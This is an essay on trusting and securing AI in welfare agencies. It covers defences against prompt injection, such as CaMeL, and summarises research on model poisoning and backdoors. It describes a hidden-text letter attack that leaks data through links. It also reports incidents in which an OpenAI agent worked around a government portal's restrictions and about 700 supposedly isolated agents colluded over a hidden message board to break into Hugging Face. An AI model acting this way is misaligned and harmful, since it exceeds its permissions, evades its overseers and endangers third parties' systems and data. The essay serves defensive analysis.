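In *A Point of View*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to trust what is trustworthy and distrust what isn't. More trust would be a bad result if it went to people who didn't deserve it. She questions whether "How can we restore trust?" is the right thing to ask after a run of scandals. Governments often ask a similar question about how to get the public to trust their AI.

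*In AI We Trust*, by the philosopher Mark Ryan (2020), quotes O'Neill's observation that deceivers can attract trust and that trustworthy people may fail to get it. If a campaign had raised trust in the Dutch tax office in 2014, it would have done harm, because parents who believed the office was treating them fairly would have been slower to find a lawyer. Misplaced mistrust is harmful too. A claimant who refuses to use a safe and accurate assistant might wait an hour on the phone for the same answer, or give up and miss a payment she was entitled to.

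This argument supports spending on making AI secure and fair before spending on persuading people that it is. The agency should also give people evidence they can use to judge the AI, and accept that some will see the evidence and decide not to trust the AI.

Most claimants can't judge an AI system themselves, because they don't have the time or expertise to inspect a model and the agency wouldn't let them. But they can check simpler things, such as whether decisions come with reasons, whether a person answers the phone and how often appeals succeed. Welfare advisers, auditors and journalists can examine the rest for them. Claimants still have to decide which of these people to believe, but they already do something similar when they choose a doctor.

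A government might also object that it can't wait for trust to follow, because a new service can't be shown to work if nobody uses it. This is a reason to start with low-risk uses, such as answering general questions, but not to encourage more trust than the evidence supports.

### Can people trust AI at all?

Ryan thinks the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. The European expert group wanted people to be able to trust both the technology and the organisations behind it. Ryan objects to including the technology, arguing that people can rely on AI but can't trust it.

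The argument starts from trust between people. Someone who trusts another person to do something has confidence in that person, believes they are competent and is vulnerable if things go wrong. Trust in AI can meet all three conditions. A claimant can feel confident that the assistant will calculate her payment correctly, the assistant may well be competent to do so, and she will suffer if it gets the sum wrong.

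Ryan then compares three accounts of trust. On the *rational* account, trust is a prediction of how someone will act, whatever their motives. On the *affective* account, we also expect them to act out of goodwill towards us. On the *normative* account, we expect them to do what they ought to do, and can hold them responsible if they don't. On these last two accounts, a person who breaks our trust has betrayed us. Ryan argues that AI has no emotions and can't bear responsibility, so it can't be trusted on either of them. It can be trusted on the rational account, but Ryan considers this reliance rather than trust, much like relying on a shelf to hold books.

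Ryan worries that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it. If the assistant gives thousands of claimants the wrong advice, an official might say the public had "lost trust in the chatbot", even though the agency had launched it without testing it properly.

One reply comes from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who suggests that people can have "quasi trust" in machines that seem to them somewhat like other people. This seems to describe people's psychology accurately, especially now that chatbots converse fluently. Ryan answers that such trust is misplaced and can leave people with a false idea of what the machine is. Both could be right, since Coeckelbergh describes how people feel and Ryan asks whether the feeling is justified.

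*'Trusting-to' and 'trusting-as'* (2022) poses a more direct challenge, arguing that whether motives matter to trust depends on the relationship between the two parties. For instance, we may want a friend to visit us in hospital because she cares about us, but we don't mind why a pharmacist hands over the right pills. If so, an AI system's lack of goodwill doesn't by itself rule out trusting it in a role like the pharmacist's. Ryan could still reply that the pharmacist is a person we can blame for a careless mistake.

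Part of the dispute is over the definition of trust. Philosophers disagree about what trust is and how it relates to reliance, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* notes. If trust means a willingness to rely on something, people can trust AI, and survey respondents who say they do probably mean something close to this. Ryan uses a narrower definition, which others need not accept.

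The point about responsibility holds under either definition and is largely consistent with the guidelines. UNESCO says it should always be possible to attribute ethical and legal responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity. Ryan wrote in 2020 about AI built for limited tasks, and today's general-purpose models and agents can do far more. But an agency still can't discipline a model or make it pay compensation. When a claimant loses a month's rent because the assistant misread her letter, she needs a person at the agency who will admit the mistake and pay her.

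## The case for not deploying AI that cannot yet be secured

Some security specialists conclude that agencies should keep AI out of jobs where a failure could do irreversible harm, at least until somebody finds a reliable way to prevent it. If a stranger reads a claimant's medical history, for example, the agency can't make it secret again, whereas it could pay back a month's rent.

People who oppose deploying AI that cannot yet be secured are mainly worried about weaknesses that compliance doesn't remove. An agency could meet every requirement in ETSI's standard, which acknowledges that AI carries extra residual risk, and its model might still follow an instruction hidden in a landlord's letter. The agency can then only limit what the model does, and for some jobs it may be right not to use the model at all.

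### Why a language model can't separate commands from data

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a clear statement of this view in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C warns that many security professionals mistake prompt injection for a familiar problem with a known solution.

The familiar problem involves SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a benefits website asks for a claimant's surname and pastes whatever she types into a database command. An attacker can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will run it. Attackers have used this trick for nearly 30 years, but it has a proper fix, called a parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately. The database treats anything in the blank as a value, so it won't run a command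 that an attacker types there.

A language model has no such blank. It predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. The system prompt, the official guidance, the claimant's question and the landlord's letter all reach it as one sequence. Developers can put markers around the letter and train the model to give less weight to instructions inside them. Both methods make attacks harder, but the markers are just more text, and training only makes the model less likely to follow the letter's instructions.

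David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program with special access that someone with less access tricks into using that access on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this vulnerability in an ordinary program, but David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model, and that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good place to use one.

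Companies that sell these models describe the problem similarly. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not something you "solve" and move on from.

The history of SQL injection also gives agencies a reason to wait. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. David C fears the same thing will happen with AI. Leaving a dangerous tool out of a new assistant is much easier than removing it once a million claimants depend on it.

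### What a malicious letter could do

Suppose the landlord's letter contains a paragraph in white type on a white background. The claimant sees an ordinary rent increase notice and uploads it. The agency's software extracts all the text, including the hidden paragraph, and passes it to the model with her question. If the attack works, the model treats the paragraph as part of its instructions and uses a tool to do something she never requested.

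What the attacker can do next depends on the model's tools. David C advises assuming that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. If the agency has tied look-ups to the logged-in claimant, the attacker can reach only her record.

The attack also needs a way to get the information to the landlord, who isn't part of the conversation. If the assistant can send email, it could email the information. Less obviously, it could include a link in its answer with the claimant's details in the web address, and clicking the link would send those details to a site the landlord controls. The agency can block both routes by giving the assistant no email tool and having ordinary software remove links to outside sites.

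The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". The benefits assistant needs the claimant's data and her letter to answer the question, but it doesn't need to contact anybody else, so the agency would lose very little by removing its ability to do so.

The claimant may never notice a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers usually had to make an AI agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times. An agency that waits for complaints will therefore miss some attacks. David C recommends logging failed tool calls as well, because attackers usually need several tries to perfect an attack.

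### Designs that limit the damage

Filters that look for malicious text are the most obvious defence, but attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. Adaptive testing, in which attackers keep adjusting their attempts to get past a particular defence, has defeated many published filters. Specialists who favour restraint place more trust in limits that hold even when the model has been fooled.

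Under a simple rule that David C takes from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model reading a text should have no more access than the person who wrote it. The agency wouldn't let a landlord open case records, so a model reading the landlord's letter shouldn't be able to open them either. This applies least privilege to the text's author rather than to the staff member or program that reads it.

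Following the rule strictly would stop the assistant from answering the claimant's question, because the answer requires both the letter and her record. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to avoid this problem, all of which aim to keep untrusted text from triggering an action with harmful consequences.

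| Pattern | How it works | Use in a benefits agency | What hidden text could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Sending claimants to the right form | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its steps before it reads any outside text | Reading a letter, then opening one record | Change the details used in a planned step |
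| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Marking letters as urgent | Get its own letter misclassified |
| Dual model | One model uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Extracting a rent figure | Supply a false figure |
| Code then execute | The model writes a short program, and ordinary software runs it | Calculating a new payment | Supply false values to the program |
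| Context minimisation | Software deletes text that the model no longer needs | Removing the claimant's question before the model writes its reply | Affect the steps before the deletion |

The last column never says "nothing", but a false rent figure is a much smaller problem than a stolen database.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known system of the "code then execute" type. One model sees only the claimant's request and turns it into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the rent question, the program might look like this:

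```
letter  = get_uploaded_letter()
rent    = ask_reading_model("What is the new rent?", letter, type=number)
record  = get_record(logged_in_claimant)
payment = calculate_payment(record, rent)
show_to_claimant(payment)
```

One model writes a program without seeing a letter that the program will process. A second model, which has no tools, reads the letter and returns a number. A paragraph hidden in the letter can make that number wrong, but it can't add a line to the program.

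This separation isn't enough on its own. Suppose the claimant asks the assistant to email proof of her benefits to the address in the letter. The program would legitimately include an email step, but hidden text could supply the attacker's address. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL handles this by attaching tags, called *capabilities*, to each piece of data. The tags record where the data came from and who may see it, so the software could detect that the address came from an untrusted letter and block the email or ask the claimant first. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on this design, the checks can stop some unsafe actions even after an attack has corrupted the model's plan, because they apply to tool calls.

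Human approval is the last safeguard, but Willison and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues worry that tired people will approve unsafe actions. Careful design can give people fewer and easier decisions. A caseworker may be unable to tell whether a letter is safe, but can check the rent against the original. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that secure designs remain valuable even when they need some human judgement, because they replace raw text with narrow questions.

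### What the restrictions cost

CaMeL's security limits how much ordinary work it can complete. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, tested both systems on AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw completed 59 and let a small number of attacks through. The exact gap may not be reliable, because the comparison comes from a competitor that had to adapt CaMeL's code to run the test.

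Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that such designs have reduced task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they consider these comparisons unfair. Earlier tests counted only the tasks that a secured agent finished without any exception to its security rules, and compared the result with an unprotected agent free to take any action, as if a person had approved each one. In practice, a sensible organisation would require human approval before an unprotected agent did anything important.

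Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, therefore also counted how often each agent would need a person's approval. Even a basic version of the secure design cut approvals by up to a third with no loss in completed tasks. Their own agent can ask a person to vouch once for a document, such as an email containing ten tasks, instead of asking them to approve each action that follows from it.

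A benefits agency would probably lose less than these tests suggest. AgentDojo includes a wide range of tasks, but most questions about housing payments need the same few steps, and programmers could write and check those steps in advance.

Security measures reduce performance much more for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, which an agency might want if its old case system has no other way in. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, adapted CaMeL to such agents and kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. Attackers could no longer add new instructions, but they could still mislead the agent with fake buttons. For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make the agent click through to a malicious site. A click has no fixed meaning, so it is hard to write a rule about which clicks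 to allow. An agency with an old case system should probably build a narrow look-up tool before it lets an agent operate the system by clicking.

### How well current models resist

Much of this would be unnecessary if models resisted nearly every attack, and the best ones have improved quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, reports results on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks in its public competitions. An attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance with 15. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, the chance was 9.2% with 15 attempts, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%.

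For tasks that used ordinary tools, as the benefits assistant would, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts was 0.0%. This is the best evidence against the case for restraint. However, Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) gives a good example of what such tests can miss. It compares attacks with a fixed goal to attacks whose goal is close to what the user actually asked for. These are the success rates on AgentDojo when the nearby goal was an incorrect result:

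| Model | Fixed goal, one attempt | Fixed goal, three attempts | Nearby goal, one attempt | Nearby goal, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 7.5% |

When the nearby goal was harmful rather than just incorrect, the rates after three attempts fell to between 2.8% and 5.7% for these models. But in a benefits system, an incorrect result can also do a lot of harm. Hidden text that gives a false rent figure looks less suspicious than hidden text that tells the assistant to email a stranger, because it looks like part of the job.

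Models were also far from fully resistant to attack in other tests. On average, attacks compromised 19.6% of runs in *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers models of varying age and ability. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

Where a model is used can matter as much as the model itself. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

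These tests may overstate the danger, because they often give attackers more information and more attempts than they would have in real life. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But this is less reassuring for a public service than for a company's internal assistant. Anyone with a benefits claim could test an attack by uploading letters to their own account, see how the assistant responded and refine the attack before sending it to somebody else.

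Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is right if one successful attack exposes a whole database, but blocking 99% of attacks may be acceptable if a successful one produces only a single wrong figure that a caseworker will check.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker may also be able to corrupt the model before the agency uses it. People used to assume that poisoning a large model required control of a fixed share of its training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

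Researchers trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained normal text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. An attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger but behaved normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

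The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it is a fairly harmless result, and today's leading models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But when the researchers trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. An attacker could plausibly place 250 documents on the public web.

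Adding clean training data doesn't always help, either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered ordinary questions in German. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 clean lists made for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name.

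Their proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether the odd behaviour goes with making lists or with the name. A model trained only on them mostly links the behaviour to making lists, so nothing unusual happens in conversation. Adding clean lists rules out that link and leaves only the name. Unrelated clean data weakened the effect, so the added data had to resemble the poisoned lists.

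A harmful version produced a smaller effect. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tests when told to care only about the grade. After the researchers added clean examples, the rate of broadly harmful answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%.

The experiments used small models, and nobody has shown the same thing in a benefits system. But they show how testing purchased training data separately could miss a backdoor. If the agency bought examples for its letter-sorting model, it might train a trial model on them alone and find nothing wrong. The backdoor could appear only after the agency mixed in thousands of its own ordinary letters. The agency would have to test the final model as well, and even then it might not know which trigger to try.

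An agency that rents a model can't check most of its training data. Limits on access are useful here because they work whatever the cause of the bad behaviour. A database that rejects a model's requests for strangers' records will reject them whether they were caused by a paragraph hidden in a document or a backdoor planted in the training data.

### The harm of leaving AI out

Refusing to use AI can hurt people too. Without a tool like the DWP's letter scanner, a letter from someone facing eviction might wait in a pile until a caseworker reached it. This harm rarely makes the news, so officials who worry about scandals may give it too little weight.

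The alternatives are not perfectly secure either. Fraudsters deceive caseworkers with forged letters and convincing phone calls, and every database has some residual risk. Agencies would still be keeping benefit records on paper if they had refused all software with unsolved security problems.

This is a convincing argument against banning AI from public services, but it doesn't justify every use. A forged letter usually fools one caseworker, who may mention it to a colleague, whereas a hidden instruction that fools an AI assistant can work repeatedly. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that transferred between scenarios and between models from different companies.

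Most of the specialists quoted here want limits rather than a ban. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) says AI agents can automate repetitive, well-defined, low-risk tasks. The difficulty is deciding which tasks are low-risk.

### Deciding by reach and reversibility

An agency can start by assuming that anyone who writes text the model reads controls the model. It should then ask how many people's information or payments that person could reach, and whether the agency could undo the harm in time for those affected to recover. The agency can correct a rent figure in its database at any time, but this won't help a claimant much if she has already been evicted.

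| | The agency can undo the harm in time | The agency can't undo the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker could reach one claimant | Use AI, with logs and an easy way to report mistakes | Have a person check the original document before anything happens |
| The attacker could reach many claimants | Reduce the reach, then decide again | Leave AI out |

An assistant that reads only typed questions and official guidance is fairly safe under this rule. A malicious question can spoil only the asker's own conversation, as long as outsiders can't edit the guidance. The rent letter is also acceptable if the assistant can open only the claimant's record and a caseworker confirms the new figure before her payment changes.

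Changing a claimant's bank account is riskier, because stolen payments may be impossible to recover and she could miss her rent. A person would have to verify the change with her, so an ordinary online form might be simpler than AI. An assistant that reads letters from strangers while searching every record in the region for "similar cases" fails on both counts. The agency should leave that feature out, even if caseworkers would find it useful.

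It is harder to decide whether an agency should use AI to sort letters. If the system wrongly marks a letter as routine, somebody in danger may not get help in time, but the same could happen without the system if the letter sat in a pile. The agency could let the AI move letters up the queue but never down or out of it, and have a separate copy of the model read each letter. A malicious letter could then do little worse than move itself up the queue.

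## Do the frameworks prevent security failures?

An agency that keeps AI out of every risky job may still have to deal with somebody else's AI. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally got into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare and the benefits service Centrelink. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The government has since released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, so we can trace it step by step and ask where a framework would have helped.

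### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

The website publishes Medicare statistics, including spending figures. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws its timeline from the documents tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a way around the Medicare portal's restrictions.

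Once inside, the agent read public and non-public files, including parts of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent deleted data, gave itself lasting access, or saw patient records, personal information or credentials (passwords and other keys). At the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese also said the agent was not believed to have reached any personal information. He said there was no sign of a wider compromise of the agency's network, though investigators were still working.

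The statement about credentials is in doubt because iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* reports that the agent did reach some. This could make the breach more serious, since credentials can give access to other systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that OpenAI's models got into the systems of four agencies that month.

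OpenAI's security team had recorded the portal breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia's public address for reporting security weaknesses. The agency's staff saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Albanese told the public on 24 September.

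Accounts of the breach differ by a day on some of these dates because of time zones. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, which was late morning on 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Albanese gave the date as 18 June, and Information Age's timeline uses 19 June. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), is dated 28 September, although it was already the 29th in Australia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) counts 84 days between the break-in and the email, but the gap is 83 days if both dates are Australian.

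### Which provisions applied at each step

The AI system attacked the portal, which was an ordinary website. ETSI designed its standard to protect AI systems, so the standard is of little use to the owner of a website that an AI agent attacks. Its requirements would apply to OpenAI, as the agent's Developer and System Operator. Services Australia had to rely on ordinary cybersecurity, which the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) describe well enough.

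Both documents are voluntary, and neither organisation has shown that it was following them in full. The table therefore describes what would have happened if both organisations had been doing so.

| Step | Who could have acted | What applied | Would compliance have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent without the usual safeguards goes online | OpenAI | ETSI's permissions rule; Govern and Protect in the CSF | Possibly, with strict limits outside the model |
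| The agent works around the portal's restrictions | OpenAI | ETSI requires logs and recommends analysing them; Detect | Logs alone would not have helped, but prompt analysis probably would |
| The portal lets it in | Services Australia | Identify and Protect | Probably |
| Nobody at the agency notices | Services Australia | Detect | The agency could have known up to 12 weeks earlier |
| OpenAI waits four weeks to report the breach | OpenAI | ETSI recommends helping those affected; Respond | Only if OpenAI had set itself a deadline |
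| The email waits in an inbox | Services Australia | Respond, including a process for outside reports | Not much, because the agency already had a process |
| The prime minister's office learns after nine days | Services Australia and other agencies | Respond | Perhaps by several days, with a plan for this kind of incident |

OpenAI's agent needed to visit websites to do its research, so ETSI's permissions rule would have allowed it onto the internet. A strict interpretation of the rule might still have helped. Research on spending mostly requires reading, so ordinary software outside the model could have blocked attempts to write to other people's servers. It could also have paused the agent for a human check after a website had refused it several times. But the rule doesn't specify either measure, and it is debatable whether a baseline standard for AI systems covers an internal research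 run at all.

Monitoring would probably have made more difference. OpenAI could find the breach in August only because it had kept records of what its agents did, which ETSI requires. ETSI only recommends analysing those records, and OpenAI did so almost two months too late. An automatic alert for any agent that creates a file on a stranger's server might have reached staff the same morning. No person could read billions of runs, but software can search them for a few kinds of obviously bad behaviour.

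Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, quotes a warning from Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security. Sharma argues that if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories can't see its own agent probing somebody else's system, other organisations should assume that they can't either unless they monitor their agents as they run. This would apply to a benefits agency with an AI assistant.

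Services Australia could have prevented the breach by finding the weakness first. After receiving OpenAI's email, the agency's staff and penetration testers (specialists who attack a system to find its weak points) confirmed the weakness within days. A test before June would therefore have had a reasonable chance of finding it, although a weakness is much easier to find when testers know where to look.

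The agency also had reasons to look. In June 2024, GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024) reported that auditors had found its arrangements for managing incidents only "partly effective". In an advisory on advanced AI issued before the breach, the government had also told agencies to expose fewer systems to attack and to replace or isolate old technology, according to dig.watch's *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. Agencies could act on this advice at their own pace until after the breach, when the government ordered departments to review their outdated systems urgently, as CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported.

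Faster repairs can interrupt services. *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks*, official Australian guidance for government and large organisations, tells boards to accept that services may be briefly unavailable while staff install fixes. This is an easy choice for a statistics website, but a benefits agency would have to avoid interrupting its service on the last day for renewing claims.

Some security researchers doubt that the agent had to break in at all. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that archived copies of the website's code directed visitors to data without requiring a login. It quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC and not the article's author, as saying it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. If the website was misconfigured, this was even more clearly a failure of ordinary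 security. However, the article came out before the text of OpenAI's email was public, and access to some data without a login doesn't by itself explain why the agent was creating files on the server.

The breach did little damage, which may be partly due to the portal's design. The portal held non-sensitive statistics and apparently no patient records. Restricting a benefits assistant's look-ups to one claimant would similarly limit the data within reach. But it is hard to say how much a deliberate barrier limited the damage in this breach, because the agent was looking for spending figures and may never have tried to reach the rest of the network.

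### Slow reports and slow reactions

OpenAI sent an email about the breach 29 days after recording it internally. According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give agencies a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. During those 29 days, anyone else who discovered the weakness could have used it. Neither ETSI's standard nor the CSF sets a deadline for warning a system's owner that an agent has entered it.

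The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A legal deadline for disclosure would probably have helped more at this step than any technical safeguard, provided it applied to foreign companies and to incidents during internal research.

The agency had its own process for receiving reports, but it worked badly. Staff checked the inbox in a "daily sweep", but the email arrived at 2:42 am on a Thursday and nobody saw it until 2:12 pm on Friday. A check at the same time every day would have found it within 24 hours. The agency would have passed an assessment that asked only whether outsiders had a way to report weaknesses. Sending a test message and timing the reply would have been a better check.

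After that, a weekend passed before staff began to validate the report. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, although OpenAI's email had offered a briefing. PM&C found that the government's incident processes were well designed for malicious attacks but not for identifying and responding to a novel incident like this one. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* had similarly argued before the breach that AI incidents don't fit neatly into any of the hazards in the national crisis framework.

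A quicker response could have let officials start checking other agencies sooner, which mattered because OpenAI's models had got into four of them, but it would not have changed what the agent read in June. The lesson for a benefits agency is to write an incident plan that starts from what has happened to its data, so that staff can tell someone without first deciding whether an AI agent counts as an attacker.

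### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was looking through its old records because of a larger incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

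In the Medicare case, OpenAI had given an agent internet access for its work, whereas at Hugging Face the barriers failed. A requirement to isolate the agents would have changed very little, because OpenAI already planned to isolate them. OpenAI needed to test the barriers against agents as capable as the ones they were meant to contain, and to watch for messages that should have been impossible.

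The incident also matters to public bodies that have never dealt with OpenAI, because an agency may download a model from a platform like Hugging Face. If an intruder altered the model's files, the agency could detect the change by checking them against the cryptographic hash that ETSI requires Developers to release, but only if it got the hash from somewhere the intruder couldn't also alter.

### Public records in a public chatbot

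Staff can cause a security failure without any attacker. In March 2025, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, an Australian state body that helps communities recover from disasters, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without permission. Its more than 12,000 rows held details of people who had applied to a programme for flood-affected homeowners. When the state government announced the leak in October, it said up to 3,000 people might be affected and that it had no evidence that anyone had made the data public.

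ETSI's standard would have done little here, because the authority neither built nor ran ChatGPT. Ordinary controls that predate chatbots fit much better. Under least privilege, the authority could have asked whether a contractor needed to download so many records at once. It could also have blocked uploads to unapproved websites, and trained contractors as well as permanent staff. Any of these might have prevented the leak.

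A simple ban on chatbots is less reliable, because people who find them useful can open one on their own phones. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) gives every employee Microsoft's Copilot chat and prohibits other chatbots. The ONS said, in reply to a freedom of information request covering the period since the start of 2022, that it knew of no data breaches or security incidents linked to the use of its data in AI chatbots. This is encouraging, but it is one organisation's account of itself, and the ONS might never learn that an employee had broken the rule at home.

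Leaks of this kind are also a small part of a larger problem. Services Australia's data breaches from malicious or criminal acts rose from seven in 2022–23 to 82 in 2024–25, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Most involved customers who had given their details and passwords to somebody impersonating the agency, which protection against prompt injection would not prevent.

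### Attacks on AI that public bodies run

The public body's own AI system was not the target in any of these cases. Users did try to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat, a government AI system, during its pilots, but none succeeded, so the pilots provide little evidence about what happens when a defence fails. Most of the evidence that attackers can hijack an assistant through a letter or web page comes from experiments and competitions.

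An attack on a benefits assistant is unlikely to be well documented. The agency would have to notice the error, trace it to hidden text in a particular document, and publish an embarrassing finding. It could trace the error only if it had kept the document and the log. A shortage of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

It is also difficult to credit an agency with preventing security failures. If a benefits agency limits look-ups to the logged-in claimant's records and then sees no security failures for a year, the control may have stopped attacks, or nobody may have attempted any. Failed tool calls in the agency's log would help show which happened.

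### What Cyber Essentials can and can't show

Older security schemes have had more time to produce results. Cyber Essentials, a British certificate covering five basic controls, dates from 2014, and researchers have studied it in several ways.

In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such and colleagues at Lancaster University assessed whether the five controls could deal with 200 known weaknesses that attackers could exploit over the internet. They judged that the controls would fully or partly deal with nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the controls help against common attacks on ordinary software when organisations apply them properly. The study doesn't cover a determined attacker with unusual skills, or an AI model that follows instructions in a letter.

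The UK government says that organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims than those without them. This does not show that the controls prevent 92% of incidents.

The difficulty is a *selection effect*, in which people who choose a treatment already differ from those who don't. Managers who get a certificate probably also replace old computers, train their staff and hire competent technicians. Suppose 1,000 certified organisations make 2 claims in a year and 1,000 uncertified ones make 25, which gives the 92% difference. If the certified organisations were already more careful, they might have made only 5 claims without the certificate. The certificate would then have prevented 3 claims out of 5, a reduction of 60%, and the other 20 claims in the gap would be due to the organisations' greater care.

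Those numbers are invented, and the true effect could be larger or smaller. Insurance claims are also an imperfect measure of incidents, because some organisations don't claim for small losses. Counting detected incidents instead can bias the comparison in the other direction. An organisation that starts reading its logs will find break-ins it used to miss, so its incident count can rise for a year or two even as its security improves.

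The wealth management company St. James's Place required its more than 2,000 partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, a version of Cyber Essentials in which an assessor tests the controls. It reported an 80% fall in security incidents. Because every partner had to take part, the fall can't be explained by more careful firms choosing to get certified. But there was no similar group without the requirement to compare them with. Companies also often tighten security after an unusually bad year, when incidents would probably fall anyway.

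The government's own 2024 impact evaluation relied heavily on surveys and interviews with organisations that use the scheme. Most of them thought it had improved their protection. They know their own systems well, but most people are reluctant to say that a certificate they paid for was useless.

Basic controls therefore probably prevent many common attacks, though nobody can reliably measure the effect. This evidence moderately supports managing AI through existing security programmes. It also moderately supports a common minimum, because the scheme sets the same five controls for every organisation. It gives much weaker support to any particular rule about AI.

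### Frameworks that agencies don't fully carry out

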